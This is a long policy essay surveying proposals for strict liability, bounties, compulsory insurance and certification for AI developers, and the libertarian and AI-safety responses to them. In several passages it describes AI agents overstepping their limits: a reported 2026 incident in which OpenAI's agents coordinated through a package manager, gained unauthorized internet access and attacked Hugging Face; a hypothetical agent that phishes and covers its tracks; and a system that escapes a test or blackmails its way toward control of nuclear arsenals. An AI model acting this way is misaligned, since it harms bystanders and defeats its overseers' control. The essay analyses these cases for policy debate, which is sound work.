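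The scheme looks strongest against secrecy, because each additional employee is another person who might report the project. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for a team of ten, 63% for a team of 100 and over 99% for a team of 500. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* cites two American cases in which such rewards worked. Michael Bawduniak received about $266 million for exposing kickbacks to doctors at the drug company Biogen, and an informant in the Ericsson bribery case received $279 million.

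These cases show that large rewards attract informants, but not how many secrets never came out. They also took a long time. Bawduniak spent seven years collecting evidence, and a project to build a dangerous AI might finish in much less time.

A lab could also pay a bounty hunter to keep quiet. *The Catches* imagines a fine of $50 million and a bounty of $10 million. If the lab offers the hunter $15 million for his silence, he gets $5 million more than the bounty and the lab saves $35 million. Hanson thinks such deals are harder to make than they look, since another hunter may find the same evidence and the first one can always come back for more money. Still, where the fine is more than about three times the bounty, he would ban these deals and most contact between hunters and insurers. But then a hunter who learns about a crime in advance can't sell a warning to the insurer and earns more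 by waiting until someone commits it, which is the worst time to step in if the crime is a dangerous training run.

Giving the bounty hunter the whole fine would remove the incentive for hush money, but it creates a loophole. According to *The Gist*, offenders can report themselves, collect their own fines and become immune to anyone else's claim. The site calls this a feature because it encourages people to confess. But a lab could pay itself a daily fine of $1 million per employee and carry on working. Hanson's rule that nobody gets a bounty when offenders turn themselves in would help, though the lab could have a friend report it instead. So the state has to keep a good part of the fine, which means it also has to police hush money.

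Foreign developers are harder to reach. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* favors a worldwide treaty. Failing that, it suggests a coalition of the United States, the European Union, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia, or American enforcement abroad modeled on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, an anti-bribery law. Either could deter a company that needs American customers or banks. China isn't in the proposed coalition, and a Chinese lab with its government's support could ignore American fines as long as its staff and money stayed at home. The site argues that American enforcement abroad is very unlikely to cause a war because it would affect only a few thousand researchers. That seems too confident, since a government may care a great deal about those researchers.

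### Insurance against robots taking most jobs

Hanson has also proposed a market for a disaster whose victims would survive to collect a payout. In *Robots took most jobs insurance*, he imagines automation suddenly displacing most workers, who own little besides their ability to earn wages. He suggests that the insurance pay out if, by a set date, the share of people in the labor force falls from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years.

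The plan needs no insurance company. Someone puts shares, bonds and real estate from around the world into a fund and splits each $100 unit into two parts. The owner of the first part gets the whole unit if the trigger occurs by a set date, and the owner of the second part gets it otherwise. If the first part sells for $2 and the second for $98, traders are putting the chance of the trigger at roughly 2%. Workers buy the first part as insurance. Investors who think the risk is overblown buy the second part and expect to end up with the whole unit. As the date approaches, workers switch to units with later dates.

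Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year. But that covers only one year's wages. Replacing 20 years of them would cost about $6,000 a year at the same rate, unless the robots made companies so productive that the fund rose sharply in value. The trigger also means that the insurance would pay nothing if participation fell to 15%, even though most workers would have lost their jobs.

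Hanson argues, as he does for foom liability, that people don't have to agree on the risk to support the plan, because the insurance is cheap if the risk is low. But the insurance only protects people against the disaster. It gives developers no new reason to slow down, because they would pay nothing extra for automating jobs. Hanson has tried for years to interest people who worry about AI in the plan, and says none has acted on it yet.

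## Libertarian and technology-policy objections to strict liability

Many writers who share Hanson's support for markets oppose strict liability for AI developers. They worry more about losing the benefits of AI than about foom, in which an AI rapidly improves itself. Most of their examples are everyday harms such as fraud, biased hiring and bad advice from chatbots. Few of them would exempt developers from liability entirely. They mostly want people who misuse an AI system to pay for the damage, and developers to pay only if they were careless.

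### Toolmakers and users

In autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the conservative site RedState objected to a planned bill on AI hacking, comparing it to charging carmakers for a robbery because the robbers drove away in one of their cars. That spring, the libertarian magazine Reason had made the same argument about guns in *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*.

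Jack Solowey of the libertarian Cato Institute made an economic objection in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, written for The Regulatory Review while Gary Gensler chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Economists want to put liability on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Solowey argued that a brokerage using a general AI model fits that description better than the model's developer. The brokerage knows how it is using the model and already has a compliance team, while the developer would have to guard against every securities violation that any customer might commit. He also expected plaintiffs to sue the developer because it has more money, even when the user was plainly to blame.

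Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, accepts in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* that developers can change a model and users can't, but argues that the developers' changes would be too broad. To stop a few people from manipulating a model into producing something illegal, a developer might block whole categories of questions or make everyone use structured prompts.

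Strict liability does not always lead to overbroad filters. Suppose misuse does $5 million of harm a year, and the only filter that stops it makes the model worth $10 million a year less to customers. A developer that could charge customers for the full $10 million would leave the filter out and pay the damages. A developer would add the filter only if doing so reduced its revenue by less than $5 million a year.

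The user may also be judgment-proof. If a swindler with $50,000 uses a model to steal and spend $20 million, making only him liable leaves the victims with nearly all the loss. He might still go to prison, and a16z wants to give law enforcement more money and technical staff to catch people like him.

The toolmaker argument, including RedState's comparison to a car used in a bank robbery, is much weaker when the system acts on its own. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to steal people's identities with phishing emails and covers its tracks, so even a careful user would not prevent or notice the crime. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was running the agents itself.

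Some opponents of strict liability make an exception for harm that no user prompted. The venture capital firm a16z favors presuming that users are liable, but only for outputs they prompted, and plaintiffs could rebut the presumption by showing that the developer was clearly responsible. Dean Ball, a former technology adviser to the Trump White House, proposed shielding developers from some lawsuits over misuse. But *Liability for Misuse of Models* quotes him as writing that OpenAI should probably face a lawsuit if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers.

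### Benefits that developers can't charge for

Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its system does, but the developer collects only part of the benefit. Partly for this reason, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan defends a negligence standard in the Yale Journal on Regulation.

Weil imagined a system with an expected profit of $50 billion and an expected harm of $80 billion, and wanted damages to stop its release. Suppose the system would also bring the public $100 billion in benefits that the developer couldn't charge for, such as cures based on its published results. The damages would still stop its release, even though its total benefit of $150 billion would exceed the expected harm.

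A court applying negligence could in principle count the public's $100 billion when deciding whether the release was reasonable, but Weil expects courts to ask only whether the developer skipped an established precaution. If he is right, a developer that took the usual precautions would release the system even if the expected harm were $800 billion.

Weil responded to worries about innovation by arguing that if AI is as valuable as people hope, companies will have strong reasons to build it even if they must pay for the harm it causes. He added that companies should pay for their pollution even when they make useful things such as steel. This is a good answer for benefits that customers pay for, because if every developer owes damages, they can all raise their prices, and customers who gain enough will keep buying. It is weaker for research that developers give away, though a government could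 support that research with grants or prizes instead of leaving accident victims to bear the cost.

Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, gave Reason the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He said it exists because researchers were free to release imperfect models and improve them in the open, and that strict liability would have discouraged this. But under strict liability a developer pays little when its system does little harm, and a wrong prediction about a protein would mostly waste a laboratory's time. The example supports Barkley's objection only if the developer's lawyers would have feared a much larger claim.

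### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's numerical parameters, so anyone can run or modify it. The developer can't see what people do with their copies, cut off a criminal's access or recall a faulty version. It also earns nothing from most copies, so it has no obvious way to pay for insurance. Liability for misuse would therefore push developers to keep their models closed, as a16z argues.

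Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute warned in 2024 that small and open-source developers could be "decimated as frivolous legal claims accumulate". In R Street's *Google's AI answers could come back to bite it*, he was concerned about unclear liability in general. He wanted Congress to extend Section 230 to AI tools; the law protects websites from many lawsuits over what their users post.

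Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, replied that open models should meet the same standards as closed ones, except for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. A developer also has reason to think hard about whether to publish a model it can't recall, and a negligence rule does little to encourage that.

Still, the argument about uncaptured benefits is strongest for open models, because much of their value goes to people who never pay for them. Lawsuits would also be harder to win. Experts on a panel reported by Keith (2026), in *Panel*, said that liability may be difficult to establish when several parties have modified an open model.

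### Lawyers and juries as regulators

Ball argues that lawsuits put the wrong people in charge. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional written after California's SB 1047 narrowly failed to become law in 2024, he noted that judges, juries and legal scholars built the American system of strict liability with hardly any votes by legislatures. He argues that trial lawyers, like other businesspeople, want a larger market, and he compares lawsuits to a casino in which a lucky few win large sums.

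The Consumer Choice Center's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Gets AI Policy Wrong* objects to a bill that would require developers to prevent "foreseeable harm". It predicts that regulators, trial lawyers and activists will interpret the phrase to suit themselves. Frazier (2025), in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, is more concerned that judges without technical expertise could shape AI in ways nobody intended. He also thinks it is too early to rely mainly on tort law while people are still working out what to expect of AI.

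These objections are stronger against negligence than against strict liability, under which juries don't have to judge how careful a developer was. But Weil's punitive damages would raise a similar problem, since they depend on a jury's estimate of the risk.

A reader of Ball's essay replied that somebody has to bear the loss. If a careless developer doesn't, an innocent bystander who could have done much less to prevent the accident will. The reader agreed that lawsuits cost too much but noted that the expense hurts victims too, and suggested making courts cheaper rather than abolishing victims' claims.

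Another objection is that liability could restrict free speech. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (2026), from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), describes two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after they trusted an encyclopedia that misidentified a poisonous species. They sued the publisher and lost, because the court feared that liability would discourage people from sharing information. FIRE cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, and expects broad liability to make chatbots refuse practical questions about health or household repairs. This is a serious objection to liability for wrong answers, but breaking into a company's servers is an action rather than advice, and FIRE accepts that the First Amendment may treat AI systems that take actions differently from those that supply information.

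### Costs that small companies can't carry

In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Daniel Lyons (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute argued that special AI rules would concentrate the industry in a few firms, because large companies can spread the cost of lawyers, audits and insurance over far more sales. He was writing about laws against biased decisions, but an insurance mandate could have the same effect. At 8% of the policy limit, a rate within the range Trout expects, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million a year. A frontier developer could pay that easily, but a startup with $5 million in revenue would have to close. Andreessen Horowitz calls the likely result a "liability cartel", though it invests in startups and so has money at stake.

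Frazier added that small companies would struggle to keep up with dozens of different state laws. Weil replied that strict liability has no compliance rules that could vary by state, so developers would have the same choice everywhere between making their systems safe enough and paying for the harm.

Liability without compulsory insurance favors small companies, because they are more likely to be judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance removes this unfair advantage, but it also keeps out some worthwhile startups.

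The usual compromise is to exempt companies that pose little danger, as Trout's insurance mandate would, but exemptions may help less than they seem to. Frazier (2026) noted in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that California's and New York's AI safety laws impose duties only on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but that startups dispute whether this spares them the burden.

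A company can also end up paying for a partner's mistakes. Suppose a startup adapts a large developer's model, the system does $50 million of harm, and a court finds the startup 10% at fault. If the developer is bankrupt, some states would let the victims collect the whole $50 million from the startup. Andreessen Horowitz would limit the startup's liability to its own share, $5 million, which would leave the victims $45 million short.

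### Competitors abroad

Some opponents fear that strict liability would slow American developers while Chinese ones carried on. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025) argued that two Senate bills, one on liability and one on government approval of models, would divert time and money from staying ahead. RedState repeated the argument after the Hugging Face attack. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reported that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned in August 2026 that excessive restrictions could drive investment out of the country.

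A foreign company that sells AI services in the United States would usually have American customers and assets, so American courts could reach it. Liability would be harder to enforce against the developer of a Chinese open-weight model that Americans download for free, because that developer might have no assets in the United States for a court to take. It would also compete with American developers whose prices included the cost of liability. Lawmakers could make the American companies that host or sell the model liable, but they could not do the same to someone abroad who used it to attack Americans.

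The same problem affects licensing, pauses and any other rule that one country adopts alone. Liability costs developers more when their systems do more harm, whereas a pause slows every developer it covers. The race argument is also a weak objection to a rule aimed at foom, because a country gains nothing by being first to build a system that kills everyone.

### What they would have instead

The simplest alternative is to leave AI under ordinary law. Lyons points out that a job applicant rejected because of his race suffers the same harm whether a supervisor, a spreadsheet or an algorithm caused it. He praises a Utah law under which a company can't defend itself by blaming its AI system. Ball's draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), would "clarify and reinforce" the common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case. It would also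 set transparency rules and a three-year national "learning period", meant to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state laws.

In his liability essay, Ball suggested replacing many lawsuits with contracts that AI systems would negotiate for each customer. A developer might promise a florist generous compensation for mistakes by the developer's agent, but offer a hospital much less because the possible harm is greater. In return, the law would shield the developer from tort claims.

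Customers would know in advance what they could recover, but bystanders would not be party to the contract. Ball says the contract could include compensation for bystanders, though neither party has much reason to offer them generous terms unless the law requires it. Customers may also get poor terms. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Ball would let lawmakers set minimum terms.

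He accepts that contracts would not handle a catastrophe such as an accidental pandemic. He also concedes that liability does little to deter one, because managers tend to disregard such extreme costs rather than spend money to prevent them. For these risks, he would consider technical standards or collective insurance like the nuclear industry's.

### Private certification

Another option is a safe harbor, which shields a company from some lawsuits if it meets stated conditions. The government would license private organizations, often called independent verification organizations, to check developers against safety standards, and developers that passed would get the safe harbor. In the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, one of the idea's originators, from the organization Fathom, describes its spread through state bills and pilot programs.

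Ball considered two versions. In one, a central regulator would oversee developers. It could be a private body like FINRA, which regulates American securities brokers. In the other, companies or a standards body would agree on good practices, and following them would protect a developer from lawsuits. A startup with a better idea could ignore the practices and rely on its insurance.

With certification, a developer knows before release what it has to do, rather than finding out from a jury afterwards. Certification could also help insurers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recommends that governments license verifiers because insurers can't currently see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist.

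The main danger is that developers will do only what the certificate requires. Suppose a certified developer discovers a flaw that the standards don't cover, and a $1 million repair would prevent $10 million of expected harm. The developer would make the repair if it had to pay for the harm, but with a complete safe harbor it would save money by leaving the flaw alone. Material Tech's *Who's Liable for AI Harms* makes this objection to California's SB 813, which would have shielded the owners of certified models from claims for injury and property damage.

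A weaker reward would leave developers some reason to go beyond the standards. Under Colorado's law on biased AI decisions, a company that complies is presumed to have taken reasonable care, but a plaintiff can try to prove otherwise. Lyons considers that too little protection for the burden involved. Ball's exception for systems that escape control is another way to narrow the safe harbor. Under it, developers could still be sued over the accidents that most concern Hanson and Weil.

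Some of the strongest opponents of AI regulation dislike private certification too. In August 2026, David Sacks, by then a former White House AI adviser, called it a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga. He feared that voluntary standards would become compulsory and disadvantage open models.

Opponents of both strict liability and certification often want Congress to limit lawsuits directly. Thierer called for a national framework in September 2025 in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* calls for federal law to separate the liability of users from that of researchers. a16z suggests caps on damages and a deadline for suing that runs from a product's release. The White House adopted part of this program in March 2026. According to The Fulcrum, its framework would not hold developers responsible when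 someone else misuses their tools and would avoid "open-ended" liability. The limit on misuse doesn't clearly cover an AI agent that attacks a company on its own, because no outsider has misused it.

### Is immunity a subsidy?

Ball lists technologies that American law has protected from lawsuits, including Covid vaccines, rocket launches, cell towers and social media. He takes this as evidence that innovation tends to happen where liability is limited. Another believer in free markets could call the same protections subsidies, because victims who cannot sue bear part of the cost of someone else's business. Heyes called nuclear power's protection a subsidy in Cato's magazine in 2002.

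The disagreement is partly about what counts as government intervention. Ball acknowledges that tort law already applies to software unless a statute says otherwise, so a new liability shield would take away existing claims. On this view, tort law is the classical liberal alternative to regulation, because it leaves companies free to act but holds them liable for the injuries they cause. Joe Lonsdale's interview, which Sacks circulated, presented liability in roughly this way. FIRE starts from the opposite premise, that the government is acting when a court imposes damages, so liability is a form of regulation.

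Carson (2025) warned in *A New Section 230* that a federal ban on state AI laws would give technology companies the kind of immunity social media companies have enjoyed. Carson is a former Democratic congressman, not a libertarian, but his complaint resembles Heyes's.

A libertarian can support tort law without supporting strict liability. Lyons and Ball would both keep negligence suits, so careless developers would still pay. But under negligence, victims bear the cost of accidents that happen despite reasonable care. If that cost is large and the developer captures most of the benefits, negligence effectively subsidizes dangerous activity. If most of the benefits go to the public, the subsidy may be worthwhile.

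The incidents of 2026 don't seem to have converted any of these writers to strict liability. Thierer, Frazier and Lyons made the arguments above before the Hugging Face attack in July, and Sacks and RedState were still resisting new rules after it. Ball has moved furthest. In June 2026, he and Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, called in a New York Times article for Congress to require independent audits of AI developers' safety claims. This went beyond the voluntary good practices Ball had suggested earlier, but it came before the attack and did not include strict liability. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* criticized the proposal as a gift to large companies. Ball also announced in June, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he was going to work for OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack the following month.

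Supporters of a negligence rule could answer that it already covers the case. At the October panel, Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through a software package manager and gained unauthorized internet access. His account raised the questions a negligence court would ask about whether OpenAI had isolated the agents properly, watched them closely enough and acted quickly once it knew. If OpenAI had done all three, Hugging Face would have to bear its own losses.

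## How AI safety advocates have received liability-first proposals

Many AI safety advocates worry that strict liability would not restrain AI developers enough, while libertarian critics say it would cost developers too much. Some advocates welcome liability as an addition to rules that apply before any harm occurs. Van der Merwe and colleagues take this view, as does the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Others, such as the blogger Peter McCluskey, would accept liability as a substitute for a pause or licensing. Weil would too, with some exceptions. A few critics think liability distracts from more direct measures.

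Eliezer Yudkowsky conditionally welcomed Hanson's proposal in a response that Hanson added to his post on Overcoming Bias: "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping." Enforcement would have to be worldwide because foom in one country would kill people in every other, and an American law would not protect Americans from a developer elsewhere. But that condition is demanding, and governments that could enforce damages and insurance rules everywhere would already have done much of the diplomatic work needed for a worldwide halt, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded by Yudkowsky, now asks for.

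### Liability in place of a pause

McCluskey at first thought Hanson's proposal was close to a total ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most human mental work. On reflection, he judged it a modest improvement on any pause or ban that was likely to happen. He wants the most ambitious AI companies worldwide to insure against $10–100 billion of damage. Trout expects the market to fail above $500 million of cover, and McCluskey's figure is 20 to 200 times that.

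McCluskey guesses that liability would give developers only a tenth of the ideal incentive, because some accidents would do more damage than any company could pay for. This doesn't trouble him much, because he isn't very worried that DeepMind would train a system it believed had a 5% chance of killing everyone. He worries more about a less responsible company that underestimates the danger. That company's insurer could charge a large premium without sharing his fears. If the insurer saw a 5% chance that a system would start a minor war, while McCluskey saw a 5% chance that it would kill everyone, the risk of a full payout on a $100 billion policy would still justify a $5 billion premium.

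McCluskey would also penalize some accidents that Hanson's formula might miss, since it applies only if somebody was hurt. He imagines a system that hacks and blackmails its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals before someone shuts it down, without clearly harming any innocent person. He suggests a penalty of about $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten.

McCluskey expects companies and insurers with money at stake to study the risks more carefully than politicians or industry committees would. He also thinks established companies would find liability harder to turn against their competitors. His scenarios all assume some international agreement on strict liability for foom-like accidents.

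| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 5% | Insurers are reluctant to sell policies, courts keep raising awards, and governments manage to suppress uninsured research |
| Leaky ban | 55% | Large companies postpone risky training, while startups find ways around the insurance rule |
| "Goldilocks" | 10% | AGI arrives a year or two later, and companies do more safety research |
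| Oligopoly | 10% | A handful of companies can afford insurance, and the world becomes slightly safer but power more concentrated |
| Full speed ahead | 20% | Companies build powerful AGI regardless of the cost of insurance |

In the Goldilocks scenario, insurers at first want more than $10 billion to cover even the most reputable companies. A year later one company buys a policy for $5 billion, and six months after that several pay $3 billion each.

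The leaky ban is by far the most likely outcome, and McCluskey can't tell whether it would make people safer. It might give safety researchers one to five more years, but it would also make reckless developers more likely to build AGI. He compares the startups to Uber and Airbnb, which competed with taxis and hotels without meeting the legal definition of either. Lawmakers would find it similarly hard to write a definition that covered all software capable of foom without also covering safe software.

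An international agreement would bring its own problems. Some countries might let flimsy insurers sell policies that would never pay out. China might see the rules as partly an attempt to exclude it from the AI revolution, which would increase the pressure on it to blockade Taiwan. McCluskey thinks the resulting chip shortage would delay AI by about a year, but he calls this a high-risk way of gaining time.

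He puts the overall chance of an important safety benefit at 5%, which he considers high given how precarious the situation looks. He doesn't explain how he gets this figure from the scenarios. He gives Goldilocks alone a 10% chance if countries reach an agreement, but doesn't say how likely an agreement is.

*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* argues more broadly for holding manufacturers liable, because apparent user errors are often design problems. On one airplane, the levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side, so pilots coming in to land kept retracting the gear by accident. A manufacturer that had to pay for the damage would have a good reason to change the levers. One supporter of this approach imagined a world in which nearly every business carried liability insurance, prices included its cost, and most regulatory agencies no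 longer existed.

Skeptics of liability-first proposals asked whether Boeing should have paid for the attacks of September 11, 2001. Estimates of the bill ranged from about $500 million to more than $35 billion. A supporter replied that airplanes are worth far more than that to the world, so manufacturers could raise their prices and survive. This answer is reasonable for airplanes, but no manufacturer could raise prices enough to cover human extinction.

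### The exchange in Lawfare

In May 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues argued on the legal website Lawfare that regulation should come first and liability second. Weil replied there that liability should be the centerpiece.

Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep tort law even after Congress had created a strong regulator. Courts can judge each accident on its facts, while an agency has to keep rewriting its rules as the technology changes. Companies may also find courts in different states harder to influence than a single agency. Damages make breaking a safety rule more expensive, which helps deter violations the regulator is unlikely to notice.

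But they don't think tort law could be the main safeguard. A case can take years or even decades, and most good claims settle, so judges get few chances to develop the law. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair. Courts would need expert witnesses, yet many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies. And under a negligence rule, a company might avoid investigating its model's dangers, in case a victim later used the records against it.

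Like Trout, van der Merwe and colleagues worry about the winner's curse, in which the most overconfident companies take the biggest risks. This is their most important objection, and because of it they would require every developer of a powerful model to take certain precautions, whatever the developer believes about the risks.

Weil accepts the worries about slow courts and overconfident developers, but would address them with a statute and compulsory insurance. He rejects the argument that strict liability would be worse for innovation than regulation. Suppose two developers could each run a $10 million test that would prevent $50 million of expected harm at one company and $1 million at the other. A regulator that can't tell them apart must require the test from both or neither. Under strict liability, the first company would run it and the second would not, provided each understood its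 own risk and could pay for the harm.

Van der Merwe and colleagues cited the Price-Anderson Act as an example of how legislatures can change liability rules. Weil read this as suggesting the Act as a possible model for AI, and objected to its cap on what companies owe. Regulators can control the risk that the cap removes from a nuclear plant's owner because engineers know how to make a plant safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Weil thinks the only rule that could ensure safety is a global ban on AI above some level of capability. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst accidents.

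But this argument could also support the ban. If nobody can make a system safe, liability will help only if it leads the developer to wait or to discover something new. In a later reply to Frazier, which the Institute for Law & AI published, Weil argued that liability can work while people still disagree about how large the risk is. That is an advantage while the evidence is unclear, but someone already convinced that the next system could kill everyone has little reason to wait for lawsuits to establish the risk.

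### What Weil leaves to other policies

In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil lists problems that would remain even under the rules he wants. One is that developers will do too little safety research, because much of the benefit goes to their competitors. He suggests prizes and subsidies to encourage more of it. Liability also works poorly for election interference, which rarely gives anyone a claim for damages, and for catastrophes that happen without a smaller accident first.

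Liability would also be much weaker if a government took over the leading AI companies, because many governments are immune from lawsuits and their officials care more about political consequences than about damages. Private companies, for their part, may be unable to defend their models against another country's hackers, however much they would owe for a theft. Weil would consider direct security rules and government help to deal with such hacking.

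He also accepts that liability may not stop a race between developers. Suppose two companies are competing for a market worth $20 billion, and each has a 50% chance of winning it if they release their systems at the same time. Waiting six months to do more safety work would cut a company's expected damages from $3 billion to $1 billion. But if only one company waits, its chance of winning falls to 30%, which costs it an expected $4 billion.

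| | Company B releases now | Company B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Company A releases now | A expects $7 billion, B expects $7 billion | A expects $11 billion, B expects $5 billion |
| Company A waits | A expects $5 billion, B expects $11 billion | A expects $9 billion, B expects $9 billion |

Each company does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both waited. They already pay for all the harm they cause, but they hurry because each can take the market from the other. Damages would have to be more than double the harm to make them wait. The companies could agree to wait, but antitrust law might prevent this. Weil suggests that antitrust exemptions may be justified.

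Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal called shared residual liability, which is aimed partly at this problem. It is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer. If developers had to cover the damages that a bankrupt competitor couldn't pay, they would have more reason to watch each other and support a joint delay. However, a company would still gain by releasing first if its competitors waited.

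### An insurance requirement instead of a license

Weil calls his insurance requirement "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. Under licensing, a regulator has to judge how much damage a model could do, how likely that is and whether the benefits justify the risk. Under Weil's scheme, the regulator would judge only how much damage the model could do, to set the amount of insurance. An insurer would estimate the likelihood of an accident, and the developer would decide whether the model was worth the premium.

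Suppose the regulator finds that a model could help with serious cyberattacks and requires the developer to carry $10 billion of insurance. An insurer that thinks there is a 1% chance of paying the full amount charges about $100 million, while one that thinks the chance is 20% charges about $2 billion. If the developer expects to make $500 million from the model, it will pay the first premium but not the second, so the regulator doesn't have to decide whether a 1% chance is acceptable.

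Involving an insurer also answers the main objection from van der Merwe and colleagues, the winner's curse. But Weil would let a developer use its investors' capital instead of insurance. A founder who underestimates the danger may well have investors who also underestimate it, and they could then avoid the insurer.

One AI safety advocate called compulsory insurance a roundabout and less effective form of licensing, since a developer would still have to convince someone that its risks were acceptable before going ahead. This is partly right, because a large enough insurance requirement would amount to a ban. But an insurer, unlike an official, loses money if it is too lenient.

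But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected harm is $80 trillion, valuing each life at $10 million. That risk would add at most $10 million to the premium for $10 billion of cover, and probably nothing, since nobody would survive to claim. A regulator who believed the risk was that high would still need the power to refuse a license.

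Nate Soares of MIRI has described a kind of insurance that would avoid this problem. Developers would pay for "apocalypse insurance" in advance, with the money going directly to everyone whose life they put at risk. With a 10% chance of extinction and the same value of life, each person would receive $1 million, for a total of $8 quadrillion. No developer could pay that, so development would have to stop. Soares argues that this follows from libertarian principles, because imposing a risk on people without paying them for it is a kind of theft. But he doesn't expect governments to manage such a scheme, so he supports a worldwide shutdown that states would enforce.

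### Critics who want something more direct

The advocate who objected to insurance also doubted that liability would change much, because Microsoft would already suffer badly if its AI caused a $1 billion disaster, and the threat of damages might add little. The advocate thought campaigners were getting drawn into abstract arguments about who should bear costs, when they could tell people plainly that AI poses extreme risks and ask for direct measures.

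Others replied that a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that show the public what went wrong, and that without liability there might never be a proper investigation. Another participant agreed with the critic and pointed out that American companies were already liable for pollution before the Environmental Protection Agency existed, but lawsuits were a slow and expensive way to control it.

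A post on the Effective Altruism Forum criticized the AI safety community's attachment to strict liability. The post favors liability for fault with the burden of proof reversed, so that a developer would have to show it had been careful. It says the law already treats airlines this way after accidents, and it calls on safety researchers to spend their time turning good practices into legal duties.

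They gave three reasons.

- Strict liability is unfair while developers have no way to guarantee how a model will behave, and high standards of care could encourage as much caution. Courts have managed to set standards for other technical products, such as chainsaws.
- Blasting and keeping wild animals have already hurt people, and everybody agrees that they are dangerous. Neither was true of catastrophic AI risk.
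- Governments want to win the AI race, so strict liability had less than a 15% chance of success. Advocates should push for proposals with more than a 40% chance.

One reader answered the point about fairness by saying that somebody has to bear the loss, much as a reader of Ball's essay had. Another said that developers shouldn't build AI if nobody can make it safe. The Hugging Face attack has since weakened the second reason a little, because an AI system caused real harm on its own, though nothing close to a global catastrophe.

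The political forecast still looks reasonable for the courts. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) cites the law professor Ryan Calo, who shares Weil's doubt that judges will impose strict liability under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. He adds that negligence suits can push companies toward better testing, as they have in computer security. Another law professor, Anat Lior, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself. If a self-driving car runs a red light, the victim may not need to know how its software works. Such an inference would help plaintiffs less after a new kind of failure that even experts couldn't explain.

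### What the advocacy groups ask for

PauseAI puts liability well below its main demands. PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty and an international agency that would approve large training runs. It would allow no general system more powerful than GPT-4 unless the developer can guarantee that it is safe. Under "other measures that effectively slow down", it also proposes making developers liable for crimes people commit with their systems. This would cover fraud committed with a chatbot, but not necessarily harm from a system that escapes its owners' control, which is Hanson's concern. In 2026, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* described the group's public demand as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately under a binding treaty.

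MIRI wants governments to act before an accident. It says researchers are not on track to solve the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) before the leading companies succeed in building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, proposed a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but keep today's safe applications available. According to MIRI, the treaty's main provisions would limit the scale of training and restrict some kinds of research.

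The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, has put more work into liability. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre combined strict liability with licensing and a ban in the appendixes to his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ calculations until countries agreed to lift the limit. Below that limit, systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would need government approval, and their developers would face strict liability. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, unable to act much on its own or safe. The rules would reward companies for building safer kinds of AI. Companies would still owe damages if an approved system did harm.

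The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures that covers only liability. It would apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run. They would be strictly liable if their models caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
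- more than $1 billion of property damage within a year.

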